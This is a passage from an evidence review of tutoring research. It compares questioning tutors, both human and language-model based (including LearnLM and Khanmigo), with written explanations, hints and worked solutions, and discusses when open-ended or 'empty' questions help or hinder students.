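The first experiment compared the short texts with the two programs and with experienced physics teachers, using 86 students. Adjusted for what the students already knew, the four groups' scores on a multiple-choice test were between 76% and 79%. Students who read the texts finished in about an hour. Those with a human tutor worked for two hours and waited even longer for the tutor to type. Those with a program worked for almost three hours, partly because the programs often failed to recognise a correct answer and made students restate it.

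A good series of questions can therefore take two or three times as long as reading and teach no more. Current language models correctly interpret far more of what students write, so they should waste less of this time. But a student still has to read each question, think about it and type a reply.

The fourth experiment had a very different result. Novices used the material from the first experiment, which was written for students who had taken college physics. They scored 74% after spoken tutoring, 66% after typed tutoring and 57% after reading the short texts. The advantage over reading was 1.64 SD for spoken tutoring and 0.80 SD for typed tutoring, both large effects by the standards of education research.

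The questions may not be the only cause of this. One tutor taught all the students in the fourth experiment, and the spoken sessions took, on average, about twice as long as the reading. The tutor may also have explained things that readers of the texts were expected to know already, such as how to analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately. A tutor who noticed that a student had never done this could stop and teach it.

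The result is compatible with the view that novices need explanations. The novices in the reading group had explanations too, but they had trouble understanding them and had no one to find out where they were lost and fill the gap. A tutor's questions are valuable here because the tutor can follow them with an explanation.

VanLehn and colleagues explain their results by proposing that dialogue was most useful when the material fell in the zone of proximal development, the range of problems that a learner can manage with help but not alone. In the fifth experiment, the shortened material seems to have been in that range for the weaker novices but not for the stronger ones. Among the weaker novices, those with a human tutor scored 62% and those who read the texts scored 46%, but the groups had only 9 and 11 students. The researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so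 it needs a new test. It is also unclear whether a computer tutor can do the same job, because neither program reliably beat the texts for these students.

### Impasses

In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring to find the moments when students learned. Two experienced tutors helped 42 university students with five problems, and the students took the same test before and after. The test measured knowledge of each physics principle separately, so the researchers could see which principles a student had learned and then examine the conversations about them.

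Learning was uncommon unless the student had reached an impasse, which means getting stuck, making an error, or doing the right thing but expressing doubt about it. Tutors' explanations at an impasse were sometimes associated with learning, and the kind that worked varied with the principle being taught. Without an impasse, explanations of any kind made little difference.

This is a good argument against explaining everything in advance, because a student who hasn't yet run into a difficulty may have no reason to pay attention to its solution. It is also an argument for helping a student who is stuck, since a tutor who asks an empty question at that point withholds something useful. The pupil who added 3/4 and 1/6 and got 4/10 has already made an error, so the tutor needs to make sure the pupil knows this and then help.

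The researchers use an invented example, based on real algebra tutoring, to show how little it can take to make an error noticeable. A student wrongly simplifies 7 − 2x to 5x. The tutor says only "Umm…", and the student notices that something looks odd. "Better think again," says the tutor, indicating that the answer is wrong without pointing to any part of the problem. "What do you think?" would not tell the student that. The tutor gives the student a short chance to find the mistake and, after ten seconds of silence, asks a scaffolded question, which is to work out 7 − 2x when x is 3.

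The study didn't test empty questions separately. The tutors taught as they normally would, and the researchers counted a question as an explanation if it mentioned part of the relevant principle. "Are there any reaction force pairs here?" counted, because it points to Newton's third law, but a content-free prompt did not. So the finding that explanations sometimes help at an impasse covers scaffolded questions as well as direct instruction.

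It also doesn't show that impasses cause learning. A student who never hesitates over a principle may already know it, or may have let the tutor apply it. Some principles are also harder than others. In a first analysis of eight students, VanLehn and colleagues found that students were more likely to learn a principle if they had applied it without the tutor's help. But after the researchers accounted for how easy each principle was to learn, none of the conversation features they had coded reliably predicted learning. The result about impasses came from a later analysis of five principles. It gives a tutor a sensible idea of when to step in, but it isn't a reason to create difficulties on purpose.

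### Discovery with and without help

All of these studies are small or cover a narrow subject. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 164 studies of discovery learning, one of the methods that Kirschner and colleagues criticised. Students without assistance did worse than students who received explicit teaching, by 0.38 SD on average across 580 comparisons. Those with assistance did better than students taught in other ways, by 0.30 SD across 360 comparisons. The helpful kinds of assistance included feedback, worked examples, scaffolding and requests for explanations.

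Unassisted discovery is the closest of these conditions to a conversation made up of empty questions, since the learner gets no information from the teacher in either case. The comparison is loose, though, because students in a discovery lesson usually have materials to investigate and can learn something from an experiment or a set of examples without help. The discovery research also concerns whole ways of teaching rather than single questions, like the studies in the dispute over minimal guidance. The 0.30 SD advantage for assisted discovery does not support asking vague questions, because the benefit came from the assistance.

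### Without a text or a teacher

In almost every experiment described here, the students had a good source of information besides the tutor's questions. Chi and colleagues' students had the passage about the heart. Rosé and colleagues' students had their lessons and a workbench that showed them whether a measurement had worked. The physics students in the 2007 experiments saw a model answer to every problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a proof or a rental contract may have only the chatbot. Asking "What does this sentence mean?" is reasonable when someone is reading a clear explanation, but much less reasonable when they came to the chatbot to get one.

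The students also had reasons to keep going through sessions that lasted for hours. Many received money or course credit, and often a person was waiting for their answer. Someone using a chatbot at home can close the window after the second unhelpful question, so a method that works when people stick with it might still fail with chatbot users.

Human tutors also have habits that protect students from bad instructions. In their 2001 experiment, Chi and colleagues asked tutors for content-free prompts, but the tutors mostly gave specific ones because they naturally responded to what the student had just said. A language model may follow a similar instruction more faithfully and do more harm as a result. The experiment is not evidence that such a chatbot works, because the human tutors did something else almost three-quarters of the time.

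The experiments support some conclusions about chatbots. Students can learn a lot without long explanations from a tutor if they have a good text and a reason to think about it. A novice struggling with difficult material can learn a lot from a tutor who asks specific questions and explains when those questions don't work. If the material is already at the right level, the same dialogue may take longer than reading without teaching more. These findings concern how people learn, so they probably hold for a software tutor that can judge what the student needs.

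None of the experiments compared empty questions with scaffolded ones while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment would need a tutor with the same knowledge in every session and students randomly assigned to one kind of question or the other, with half of each group given a textbook. The studies so far suggest that good readers with a textbook would lose little from empty questions, and that beginners without one would lose the most.

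## Experiments with language-model tutors

In an experiment by Asher and colleagues, a tutor that asked questions took much longer than a written explanation but taught more. The researchers had predicted the extra time but expected no gain in learning.

The participants were 400 American adults, recruited online and paid $4 each. At the start, none could write an equation for a simple fencing problem. They then practised on three problems about rectangular fences: one with a gate, one with dividers inside, and one built from materials at different prices. They had to attempt each problem before getting feedback, which came in four forms, and they took a test straight after the practice.

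| Feedback after each attempt | Score on the practised skills | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The correct equation | 41% | 6.8 |
| The correct equation and a general explanation | 48% | 6.8 |
| The same, plus an explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 |
| A conversation with a tutor that asked scaffolded questions | 54% | 13.3 |

The tutor had the correct equation and the general explanation, and it led people to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On the test questions that were harder versions of the practice problems, its students scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two groups that got explanations (0.24 SD, p = .048). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in twenty. The tutor made no reliable difference on the other two questions, which went beyond what people had practised.

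People who talked with the tutor found the session 0.39 SD less frustrating than those who read explanations, even though it took almost twice as long. They also felt better prepared for the test, by 0.52 SD, which was about twice their gain in scores on the practised skills. This is another reason to be careful about judging a tutor by its ratings.

Neither kind of explanation reliably worked better than showing only the correct equation. People can often work out what went wrong by comparing their own equation with the correct one, which an empty question doesn't give them.

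### A conversation about a gate

Asher and colleagues include a sample conversation that shows how the tutor used a participant's errors. In the problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but the participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one side.

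There are at least two possible reasons for this. The participant might not have known how to find the perimeter of a rectangle, or might have removed a side because of the gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be if there were no gate. The participant answered 2x + 2y = 500, which showed the tutor that the participant knew how to find the perimeter. The question also helped the participant, who had now written most of the correct equation.

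The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate would change the amount of fencing needed. This was its most open question, but it was about the one feature that the participant had handled wrongly. The participant replied, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". The reply showed that the participant had treated the 10-foot gap as the entire side.

In its last question, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only a 10-foot section, and how to write the length of the side with just the opening subtracted. The participant wrote the correct equation, and the tutor confirmed it and explained why it was right.

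By that point the tutor had already mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening, so the participant only had to write this down. Like AutoTutor, it supplied more of the answer each time the participant failed to produce it. It was also slow to point out the mistake. Its first reply praised the participant for using x and y but didn't say that the equation was wrong.

Asking "What do you think?" would probably have failed at each of these points, since the participant believed their reason for removing the side. They needed to consider how wide the gate was compared with the side, and the tutor asked about that. This is one conversation the researchers chose to print, and many others went less well, since 36% of errors ended without the person finding the correct equation.

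### When the tutor stops asking

A small program, separate from the language model, checked each equation and chose the tutor's instructions. For the first six replies, it instructed the tutor not to give the answer. If the person still had no correct equation after that, it instructed the tutor to state the equation and explain it step by step. The chat ended after at most eight replies. A rule like this, which sets when a tutor must stop withholding the answer, can be called a release rule.

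The program also switched the tutor's instructions when a person got the equation right. The tutor then had to confirm the answer, explain it briefly and stop without asking a follow-up question.

A release rule limits the damage from bad questions. If the tutor misjudges what a learner knows, the learner loses a few minutes and still gets an explanation. The rule also sets when the tutor gives up, which the language model might otherwise do too late or not at all.

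But Asher and colleagues tested only one limit, so their results don't show that six replies is better than two or ten. A fixed limit is also crude, because someone who has twice said "I have no idea" needs the answer sooner than someone who is one term away from it. Researchers have barely studied this. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), which covers tutors that withhold answers, reports no known earlier study of whether such a tutor's help changes as a student stays stuck.

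### How much the fence experiment can show

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the tutor took longer. The other groups finished three problems in about seven minutes and could have practised on nearly three more in the time the tutor took. Asher and colleagues expect that the tutor would still be more effective for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

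The groups differed in other ways besides the questions. Only people with the tutor could retry a problem after an error, and they also got smaller steps, comments on their own work and a friendly, encouraging tone. Any of these could have produced some of the gain. Within the tutored group, people who corrected more of their errors scored higher and enjoyed the session more, but they may simply have been better at maths.

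The test came immediately after practice, so the experiment doesn't show what people would remember a week later. The participants were also adults paid to finish, and a teenager doing homework might not answer six questions about a fence.

### Withholding the answer

Many developers tell their AI tutors to withhold answers because students can otherwise get through their practice without learning much. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment by Bastani and others (2025), which *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises. High-school maths students practised with unrestricted GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Both versions improved students' performance during practice. When students later took an exam without AI, those who had used unrestricted GPT-4 did worse than those who had practised without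 AI.

The version that gave hints largely removed this harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who had practised with a textbook and their notes. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably give better hints.

The experiment is a good reason for a tutor not to give every answer on request. The tutor that did no harm gave hints, so the experiment doesn't support asking empty questions.

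*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI tutors with graduate students on a robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and could look up the course materials, including solutions to the exercises. One asked open-ended questions throughout instead of giving direct solutions. The other made students improve their request first, by making it clearer or by saying what they already understood, and then answered it.

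Students used their tutor in three lab sessions over six weeks. In the first session, students whose tutor asked questions did about 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks than the other group, but this difference disappeared in the later sessions. The two groups learned about the same amount in the first two sessions. In the third, the students whose tutor asked questions improved by 0.72 SD more than the others.

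That last result is weaker than it looks. The students with the question-asking tutor started the third session 0.52 SD behind, so they finished only about 0.2 SD ahead. A group that happens to score low on one test will usually score closer to the average on the next, whatever happens in between. The analysis also covers only 66 students.

Later, 52 students used an ordinary chatbot for a three-week project. Of the 29 who had used the question-asking tutor, 13 mostly asked the chatbot to help them understand things, compared with 4 of the other 23. If this holds up in larger studies, being asked questions may teach people to ask better ones. Students who mostly asked for help understanding things also tended to be in groups that understood their projects better, though they may have been more interested in the subject to begin with.

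It is unclear how many of the tutor's questions were empty. Brender and colleagues describe the questions as prompting students to clarify their understanding and move their reasoning towards a solution. Scaffolded questions would do this, but a tutor instructed to keep asking open-ended questions could easily ask some empty ones too. The students rated this tutor lower than the other one, whereas Asher and colleagues' participants liked being asked questions. This may be because Asher and colleagues' tutor asked about a specific error and stopped after a few minutes, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

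### Asking after an attempt

A tutor can ask a much better question after the learner has tried the problem. If a student pastes in a problem and writes "help", the tutor may be able to solve it but has no information about what the student finds difficult. Once the student writes an incorrect equation, such as x + 2y = 500, the tutor can ask about the error. An attempt-first design, which gives help only after the learner has tried, makes empty questions easier to avoid and doesn't require the learner to know when to ask for help. In a two-year trial of Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, students could open the chat when they wanted to. Asher and colleagues note that students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors.

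Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that gave most of its help after students made mistakes. They ran the experiment on NUMI, a maths practice website, with more than 6,000 students aged about 11 to 14 in Tennessee. Each student used the site for one class period in March 2026 and took a short test about a week later. All students had the same videos and practice questions. After a mistake, students without the tutor saw a worked solution, whereas the tutor named the likely misconception and went through the solution one step at a time, with a short question at each step.

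These questions were narrow. Most asked for a yes or no, a choice between options, or a short answer. Students could also press a "Help me get started" button before trying a problem. The tutor then offered two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception. After the student chose, the tutor explained which step was correct. The button then disappeared until the student had tried two more questions.

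Half of the students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The others could move on more freely. Among students with the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor changed what happened after a mistake:

| After a mistake | Worked solution only | With the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt correct | 32% | 40% |
| Attempts needed to get a correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes needed to get a correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |

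As in the fence experiment, learners succeeded more often but took longer. These figures are not directly comparable, because students with the tutor made fewer mistakes, and may have made different kinds of mistakes.

The test a week later is more reliable. On a question about the first exercise they had practised, 40.2% of the students with the tutor answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The difference just missed the usual standard for a reliable result (p = .065). The two groups did equally well on a similar question about a topic they had not practised, so the small difference may well reflect something the first group learned from the tutor. Slow loading during the first few days may have reduced the benefit, since the tutor had to exchange many more messages with the website.

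Oreopoulos and colleagues also found that extra practice alone did not improve test scores. Among students without the tutor, those under the three-in-a-row rule did almost five more questions in the first exercise and were 29 percentage points more likely to get three correct answers in a row. A week later, they did no better on the test than students who had been free to move on. A tutor that keeps saying "Try again" might therefore produce a run of right answers but very little lasting knowledge. The AI tutor without the three-in-a-row rule made no detectable difference on the test either.

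### Human tutors editing the questions

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The students used Eedi, a maths website for schools. When a student got a question wrong, the website gave a prewritten hint or opened a chat. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

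Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option matches a common misconception. Before LearnLM asked a student anything, the website gave it the question, the student's wrong choice and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Its instructions were to write short Socratic messages, ask one question at a time and not give answers.

| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
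|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on retrying the same question | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56% | 61% | 66% |

Students clearly did better on the retry after a conversation than after the hints. The results on the next topic are more interesting because students had to answer a new question without help, and supervised LearnLM still beat the hints by about 10 percentage points. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial didn't follow individual students long enough to show whether the benefits lasted.

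The tutors' edits are some of the best evidence about when questions stop helping. They sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the drafts they did change, 44% (about one in nine of all drafts) needed a different pace, usually because the student had found the answer and should have been allowed to move on.

In one case, a student had picked the right option, and LearnLM's draft asked them to explain in their own words why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with an explanation that, after subtracting 3, the student had to multiply the whole expression p − 3 by 4. The question could have followed any correct answer, but it wasn't clearly empty, because explaining a correct answer can help people learn and the reply might have revealed a lucky guess. The tutor evidently thought the student would gain more from a one-line explanation at that point.

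One supervising tutor said that students "quite often" got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question". Another described children who had solved the problem and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to think more deeply about it. Asher and colleagues' instruction to stop after a correct answer would prevent much of this.

Other edits made a question more specific. When one student was reading numbers off a graph, LearnLM drafted a question asking what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", which would have left the student guessing what the tutor wanted. The tutor instead asked how many students were in the class, which was the quantity the student needed.

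The tutors also learned from LearnLM. One tutor said they used to try to identify the misconception themselves, but LearnLM had led them to ask students what made them choose an answer. On Eedi, the wrong choice already points to a likely misconception, so this question is most useful when the tutor doubts that the usual explanation applies.

Because of this editing, the trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would have taught by itself. Students saw its questions after an experienced teacher had removed many that were likely to annoy them. LearnLM was also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, so a current model might need less correction.

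The reverse arrangement, in which a human tutor writes the messages and a language model makes suggestions, has also had good results. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of one such program, Tutor CoPilot. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were more likely to master a topic. The students of lower-rated tutors gained the most. These gains can't all be attributed to the extra questions, because the suggestions may have improved other parts of the tutoring too.

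### Choosing help by its results

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring what happens when a tutor offers no help. It studied a system that used help written by experts, not a language-model tutor, in six online science courses run by the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When a student got a question wrong, the system picked one piece of help at random and asked the student to try again. The help could be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, a list of definitions, or a clue such as the first letter of the answer. For some questions, the system could also pick no help and only ask the student to try again.

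With data from a million students, the researchers could compare individual hints. On one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, the results were:

| Help before the second attempt | Correct on the second attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| A hint that "mono-" means single or alone | 69% |
| A paragraph from the lesson | 77% |
| A hint about the meaning of "integral" | 26% |
| Definitions of "cytoplasm" and "protein" | 26% |

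Two of the four kinds of help produced worse results than no help. They used words related to the question but didn't supply what the student was missing. A tutor's question can fail in the same way. For example, "What does 'integral' mean?" would draw on the tutor's knowledge of the subject, so it wouldn't be empty, but it would probably have done little for these students.

Across 1,336 biology questions, giving students help raised their success on the second attempt by an average of 6.1 percentage points compared with giving none. The average was low partly because many of the experts' hints had no effect. The researchers then trained the system to choose the most effective help for each question, judged by students' second attempts and their performance over the whole session. For biology, it chose a paragraph from the lesson about half of the time, a hint for at most 16% of questions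 of any type, and no help for 2% to 7%. In a live test in biology, success on the second attempt was 68.3% when the system chose the help, compared with 58.5% when the help was chosen at random.

Most of the questions tested recall, so the result is weaker support for telling over asking than it looks. One question was what a grasshopper's exoskeleton is made of. Someone who has never heard of chitin can't reason their way to it, so a tutor might as well tell them. By contrast, a student who forgets to subtract a gate from a fence already knows most of what they need to solve the problem. Even in the membrane example, students who got the hint about "mono-" did slightly better over the whole session than those who got the paragraph, although the difference was within the margin of error.

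Schmucker and colleagues also tried matching the help to the student, but in tests of about 7,500 pieces of help, they found only four cases in which this reliably improved a result. The system chose help using information such as a student's past scores and speed, not the wrong answer they had just given, so it couldn't respond to the specific mistake as a good tutor does with x + 2y = 500. Asher and colleagues' personalised explanations used the person's error but didn't help either, perhaps because they were added to a general explanation and gave people more to read.

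### What the trials compared

Each of these trials compared one whole method of helping learners with another, so none compared empty questions with scaffolded ones. Most of the tutors that asked questions based them on what they knew about the learner's mistake.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Closest thing to an empty question |
|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Scaffolded questions, explanations or the correct answer | None by design |
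| Bastani and others | GPT-4 with answers, GPT-4 with hints, or no AI | None by design |
| Brender and colleagues | Open-ended questions, or answers after a better request | Possibly some of the open-ended questions |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Step-by-step questions or a worked solution, with or without the three-in-a-row rule | None by design |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | Prewritten hints, a human tutor, or LearnLM with a supervisor | Requests to explain an answer that was already right |
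| Schmucker and colleagues | Different pieces of written help, or none | "Try again" with no help |

"Try again" is the closest substitute for an empty question, and specific help usually worked better. "Try again" is more informative than "What do you think?" because it tells the student that the first answer was wrong. An empty question could therefore set students back by more than the 6.1 points Schmucker and colleagues found, or by less if the tutor gives proper help in its next message.

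Trials that compare an AI tutor with ordinary teaching also can't show what the tutor's questions contribute, because they measure the effect of the whole system. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), for example, reports a benefit from the system as a whole.

Asher and colleagues could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by repeating their fence problems with two tutors that follow the same release rule. One would ask scaffolded questions as before, and the other would say "What do you think?" until the sixth reply. They would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 SD. They spent about 12 cents per person on the language model, so if each participant were paid $4, the comparison would cost a little over $2,200, plus recruitment and screening.

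## How students used question-asking tutors in schools and courses

In most of the experiments with language-model tutors, a conversation opened automatically or the researchers asked people to have one. In ordinary use, students decide whether to ask a tutor for help and whether to answer its questions. The most detailed evidence on these choices is in *One Click Away* (2026), for which Oreopoulos and Low followed struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students practised maths on Khan Academy, a non-profit website of lessons and exercises, and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, at any time, but most seldom did.

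### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in March 2023, using GPT-4. In an interview with Hess (2025), *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?*, the organisation's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, described an early experiment in which the team told the model that it was a Socratic tutor and should lead the student to answers instead of giving them. This changed the model's replies at once, but a few sentences of instructions weren't enough to make it tutor consistently. The same instructions produced a different reply each time, and when the team made them longer, the model stopped following parts of them.

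In each Tennessee school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The students were behind in maths and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. Khanmigo responded with hints, questions and small steps for the problem on the screen, but not answers. For most of the trial, students had to click an icon or a suggested request to start a conversation.

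Students assigned to Khan Academy practised on it for about 30 minutes a week. Over a school year they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) more in maths than students who weren't assigned to it. Nearly all of this came from the second year, when they practised more. The first year's effect was 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

Practice alone could account for these gains. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found that students gained about 0.005 SD per hour of practice on average, and about 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. The Tennessee students gained about 0.007 SD per hour. But no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't show whether the tutor helped a little, had no effect, or held students back a little.

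### What the students typed

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to records of their exercises. Almost all (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student sent one on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Students sent only slightly more messages when they made a mistake, averaging 1.1 in sessions with a mistake and 0.8 in sessions without one.

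The researchers then sorted the messages into five kinds:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, such as "6 x 8" | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request, such as "Help me check my answer" | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk", a plain yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

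Only about one message in seven contained a question or any reasoning, but Oreopoulos and Low point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the students were uninterested. A student who types only a number may be doing as little as possible, or may be doing exactly what a Socratic tutor asked. If the tutor asks which number the short hand of a clock is pointing to, "3" is a complete reply. A tutor that broke problems into smaller, better steps would probably get even more bare answers, so a high share of them isn't a sign of bad questions. Some of the "low effort" messages are ambiguous in the same way, because yes or no is the right reply to some questions.

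DiCerbo reads students' chats too, and told Hess that in some of them students answer Khanmigo's questions and then ask their own. In many others they reply "I don't know" or, in DiCerbo's recent favourite, "Bro, IDK." DiCerbo attributes these replies partly to a lack of effort and partly to some students being unable to tell what they know and what they need help with. Students who can't tell will also struggle to answer a vague question, so their "IDK" may be honest, but it looks the same in a chat log as one from a student who isn't trying.

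### What Khanmigo asked

Oreopoulos and Low sorted the students' messages but not Khanmigo's, so their figures don't include a count of empty questions. They did publish some lightly altered exchanges, which they chose to illustrate the different kinds of student message. Here is how Khanmigo's questions in those exchanges fit the definitions used so far:

| Situation | Khanmigo's question | Kind of question |
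|---|---|---|
| The student wrote 48 in a problem about a triangle | How did you get that? | Clarifying |
| The student correctly said that an angle was 60 degrees | How did you figure it out? | Content-free but useful |
| The student asked what "perpendicular" means | After a definition: can you spot any lines like that in your picture? | Scaffolded |
| The student clicked a request for help checking an answer | How did you pick your points for the rectangle? | Clarifying, but doesn't tell the student whether the answer is right |
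| The student clicked a request for help solving a problem | What do you notice about the points on the number line? | Close to empty |
| A problem about reading clocks | What do you notice about the hour hands on the clocks? | Vague, but followed by a better question |
| The student had got a problem wrong and asked for the answer | What do you notice about the rectangle's rows and columns? | Close to empty |

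The question about 60 degrees could follow any correct answer, but it still drew out the student's reasoning. The student explained that the angle was smaller than a right angle and 60 was the only option below 90. This showed that the student had ruled out the other options and may not have been able to measure the angle. The student who wrote 48 said they had multiplied 6 by 8. Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked whether the student remembered what to do next for a triangle. This scaffolded question keeps the part the student got right and points to the missing step.

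Three of the other questions start with "What do you notice about" and then name something in the picture. A question about hour hands makes sense only for a problem with clocks, so it uses some knowledge of the problem. But it would fit any answer a student might give, right or wrong, so it uses no knowledge of the student.

When the student with the clocks replied "idk", Khanmigo told them to look at the short hand and asked which number it was pointing to. This was much better than the first question because it showed the student which hand mattered and asked for something they could read off the picture. The first question wasn't empty, since "idk" led to more specific help, as when a tutor follows a pump with a hint. But Khanmigo could have saved the student a turn by starting with the second question.

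The exchange about the rectangle went worse. After the question about rows and columns, the student told Khanmigo to just give the answer, adding, "I already got it wrong so theres no point doing it again". A tutor with access to the student's wrong answer could have asked about that instead. But the student objected to redoing a problem they had already gotten wrong, so a better question might not have changed their mind.

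One button students could click read "Help me solve this. Ask me one question at a time." Khan Academy wrote that text, so students who clicked it wanted help but may not have wanted to be asked questions.

### Did the questions drive students away?

In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, the education journalist Jill Barshay (2026) reports that many students tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it asked questions or gave hints instead.

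Some evidence fits this account. WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* quotes a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo when it first came out. The teacher's students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. In Tennessee, Khan Academy changed the website in January 2026 so that the chat opened without a click, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. If the click had been the main obstacle, students should have sent more. Perhaps they had already tried Khanmigo and didn't like what it offered, although students who didn't want help from anyone would have behaved the same way.

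But Oreopoulos and Low's figures don't show students leaving. Among those still in the remedial sessions, the average number of conversations stayed at about 2.6 a week from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. If refusals had kept driving students away over the year, this number should have dropped. It did fall relative to practice time, which rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week. Some students may also have given up in their first few days without this showing in the average, or a few heavy users may have made up for others who lost interest. Testing Barshay's account properly would require data on what each student did after Khanmigo first refused to give an answer, which the published figures don't include.

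Students' requests for answers belong to the low-effort group, so they made up at most 12.6% of all messages in the logs. This is a share of messages, not students, so a student who asked once, got a question back and never returned would barely affect it.

Students often ignore educational software, whether or not it asks them questions. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes trials at two school districts in which Stanford researchers hoped that young children would use an AI reading tutor for an hour a week. The children averaged between two and ten minutes, depending on the district and on whether they had a person to encourage them. Many never logged on, so the tutor's questions can't have put them off. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the reading trials suggest that its usage would have been low even with excellent questions.

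Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on the use of another maths tutor, Goblins, by 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Goblins gives step-by-step help in text, on a virtual whiteboard or out loud, through a cartoon version of the student's own teacher. Half of the students used it for at least two problems a week, which is a lot for this kind of software. However, this figure counts problems solved, many of which teachers had assigned, rather than conversations with the tutor. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, about the average time that the Tennessee students spent on Khan Academy. These numbers can't show whether students prefer a tutor that talks, though they may well do so.

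The Tennessee students also had a teacher in the room, shared with only a few other students. Asking the teacher may have been quicker than typing to Khanmigo, and the logs would not have recorded it.

Oreopoulos and Low mostly blame students' reluctance to seek help. Working through a mistake takes effort now and helps only much later, if at all, and struggling students are the least likely to ask for help unprompted. They conclude that the lack of conversation is "less a defect of the AI tutor than a lack of interest". Their data don't establish this explanation any more firmly than Barshay's. They didn't rate Khanmigo's replies or compare it with a tutor that asked better questions, so they can't tell how many students would have kept talking to a better one.

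Both explanations are probably partly right. Most of these students probably wouldn't have talked much to any tutor that waited for them to start, and vague questions probably lost some of the students who did start. Researchers can't separate the two effects using logs, because logs don't contain the conversations students would have had with a different tutor. Comparing students who got vague questions with students who got specific ones isn't enough either. A student who writes "whats the answer" is likely to get a different question from one who asks what "perpendicular" means, and was probably less interested to begin with.

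Khan Academy could test two kinds of question by randomly choosing which one Khanmigo asks when a student requests the answer after a mistake. One would ask what the student notices about the picture, and the other would name the student's error. Khan Academy could then compare how many students in each group reply, solve the next problem on their own and open the chat again the following week. Such a test shouldn't take long, since students and teachers have about 269,000 interactions with Khanmigo on an average weekday, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.

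### The 2026 redesign

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, had admitted before the trial was published that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for many students. He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which some will do but most won't. Khan Academy says only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, much lower than the 96% in Tennessee, where students had time set aside for Khan Academy and a single message counted as use.

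In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan argued for focusing on a gain of 0.14 SD rather than 0.06 or 0.08 SD. Oreopoulos and Low calculated the 0.14 SD by dividing the second-year gain of all assigned students, including those who had caught up and left, by the share of the time that students actually spent in the remedial sessions, about 61%. They didn't separately measure students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, although Khan described the figure as those students' gain. The calculation assumes that students who left got no further benefit from what they had done. If they did benefit, 0.14 SD is too high. It is still a reasonable rough estimate of the effect of a full year of Khan Academy on such students, but it includes all of their practice and doesn't isolate the effect of Khanmigo's questions.

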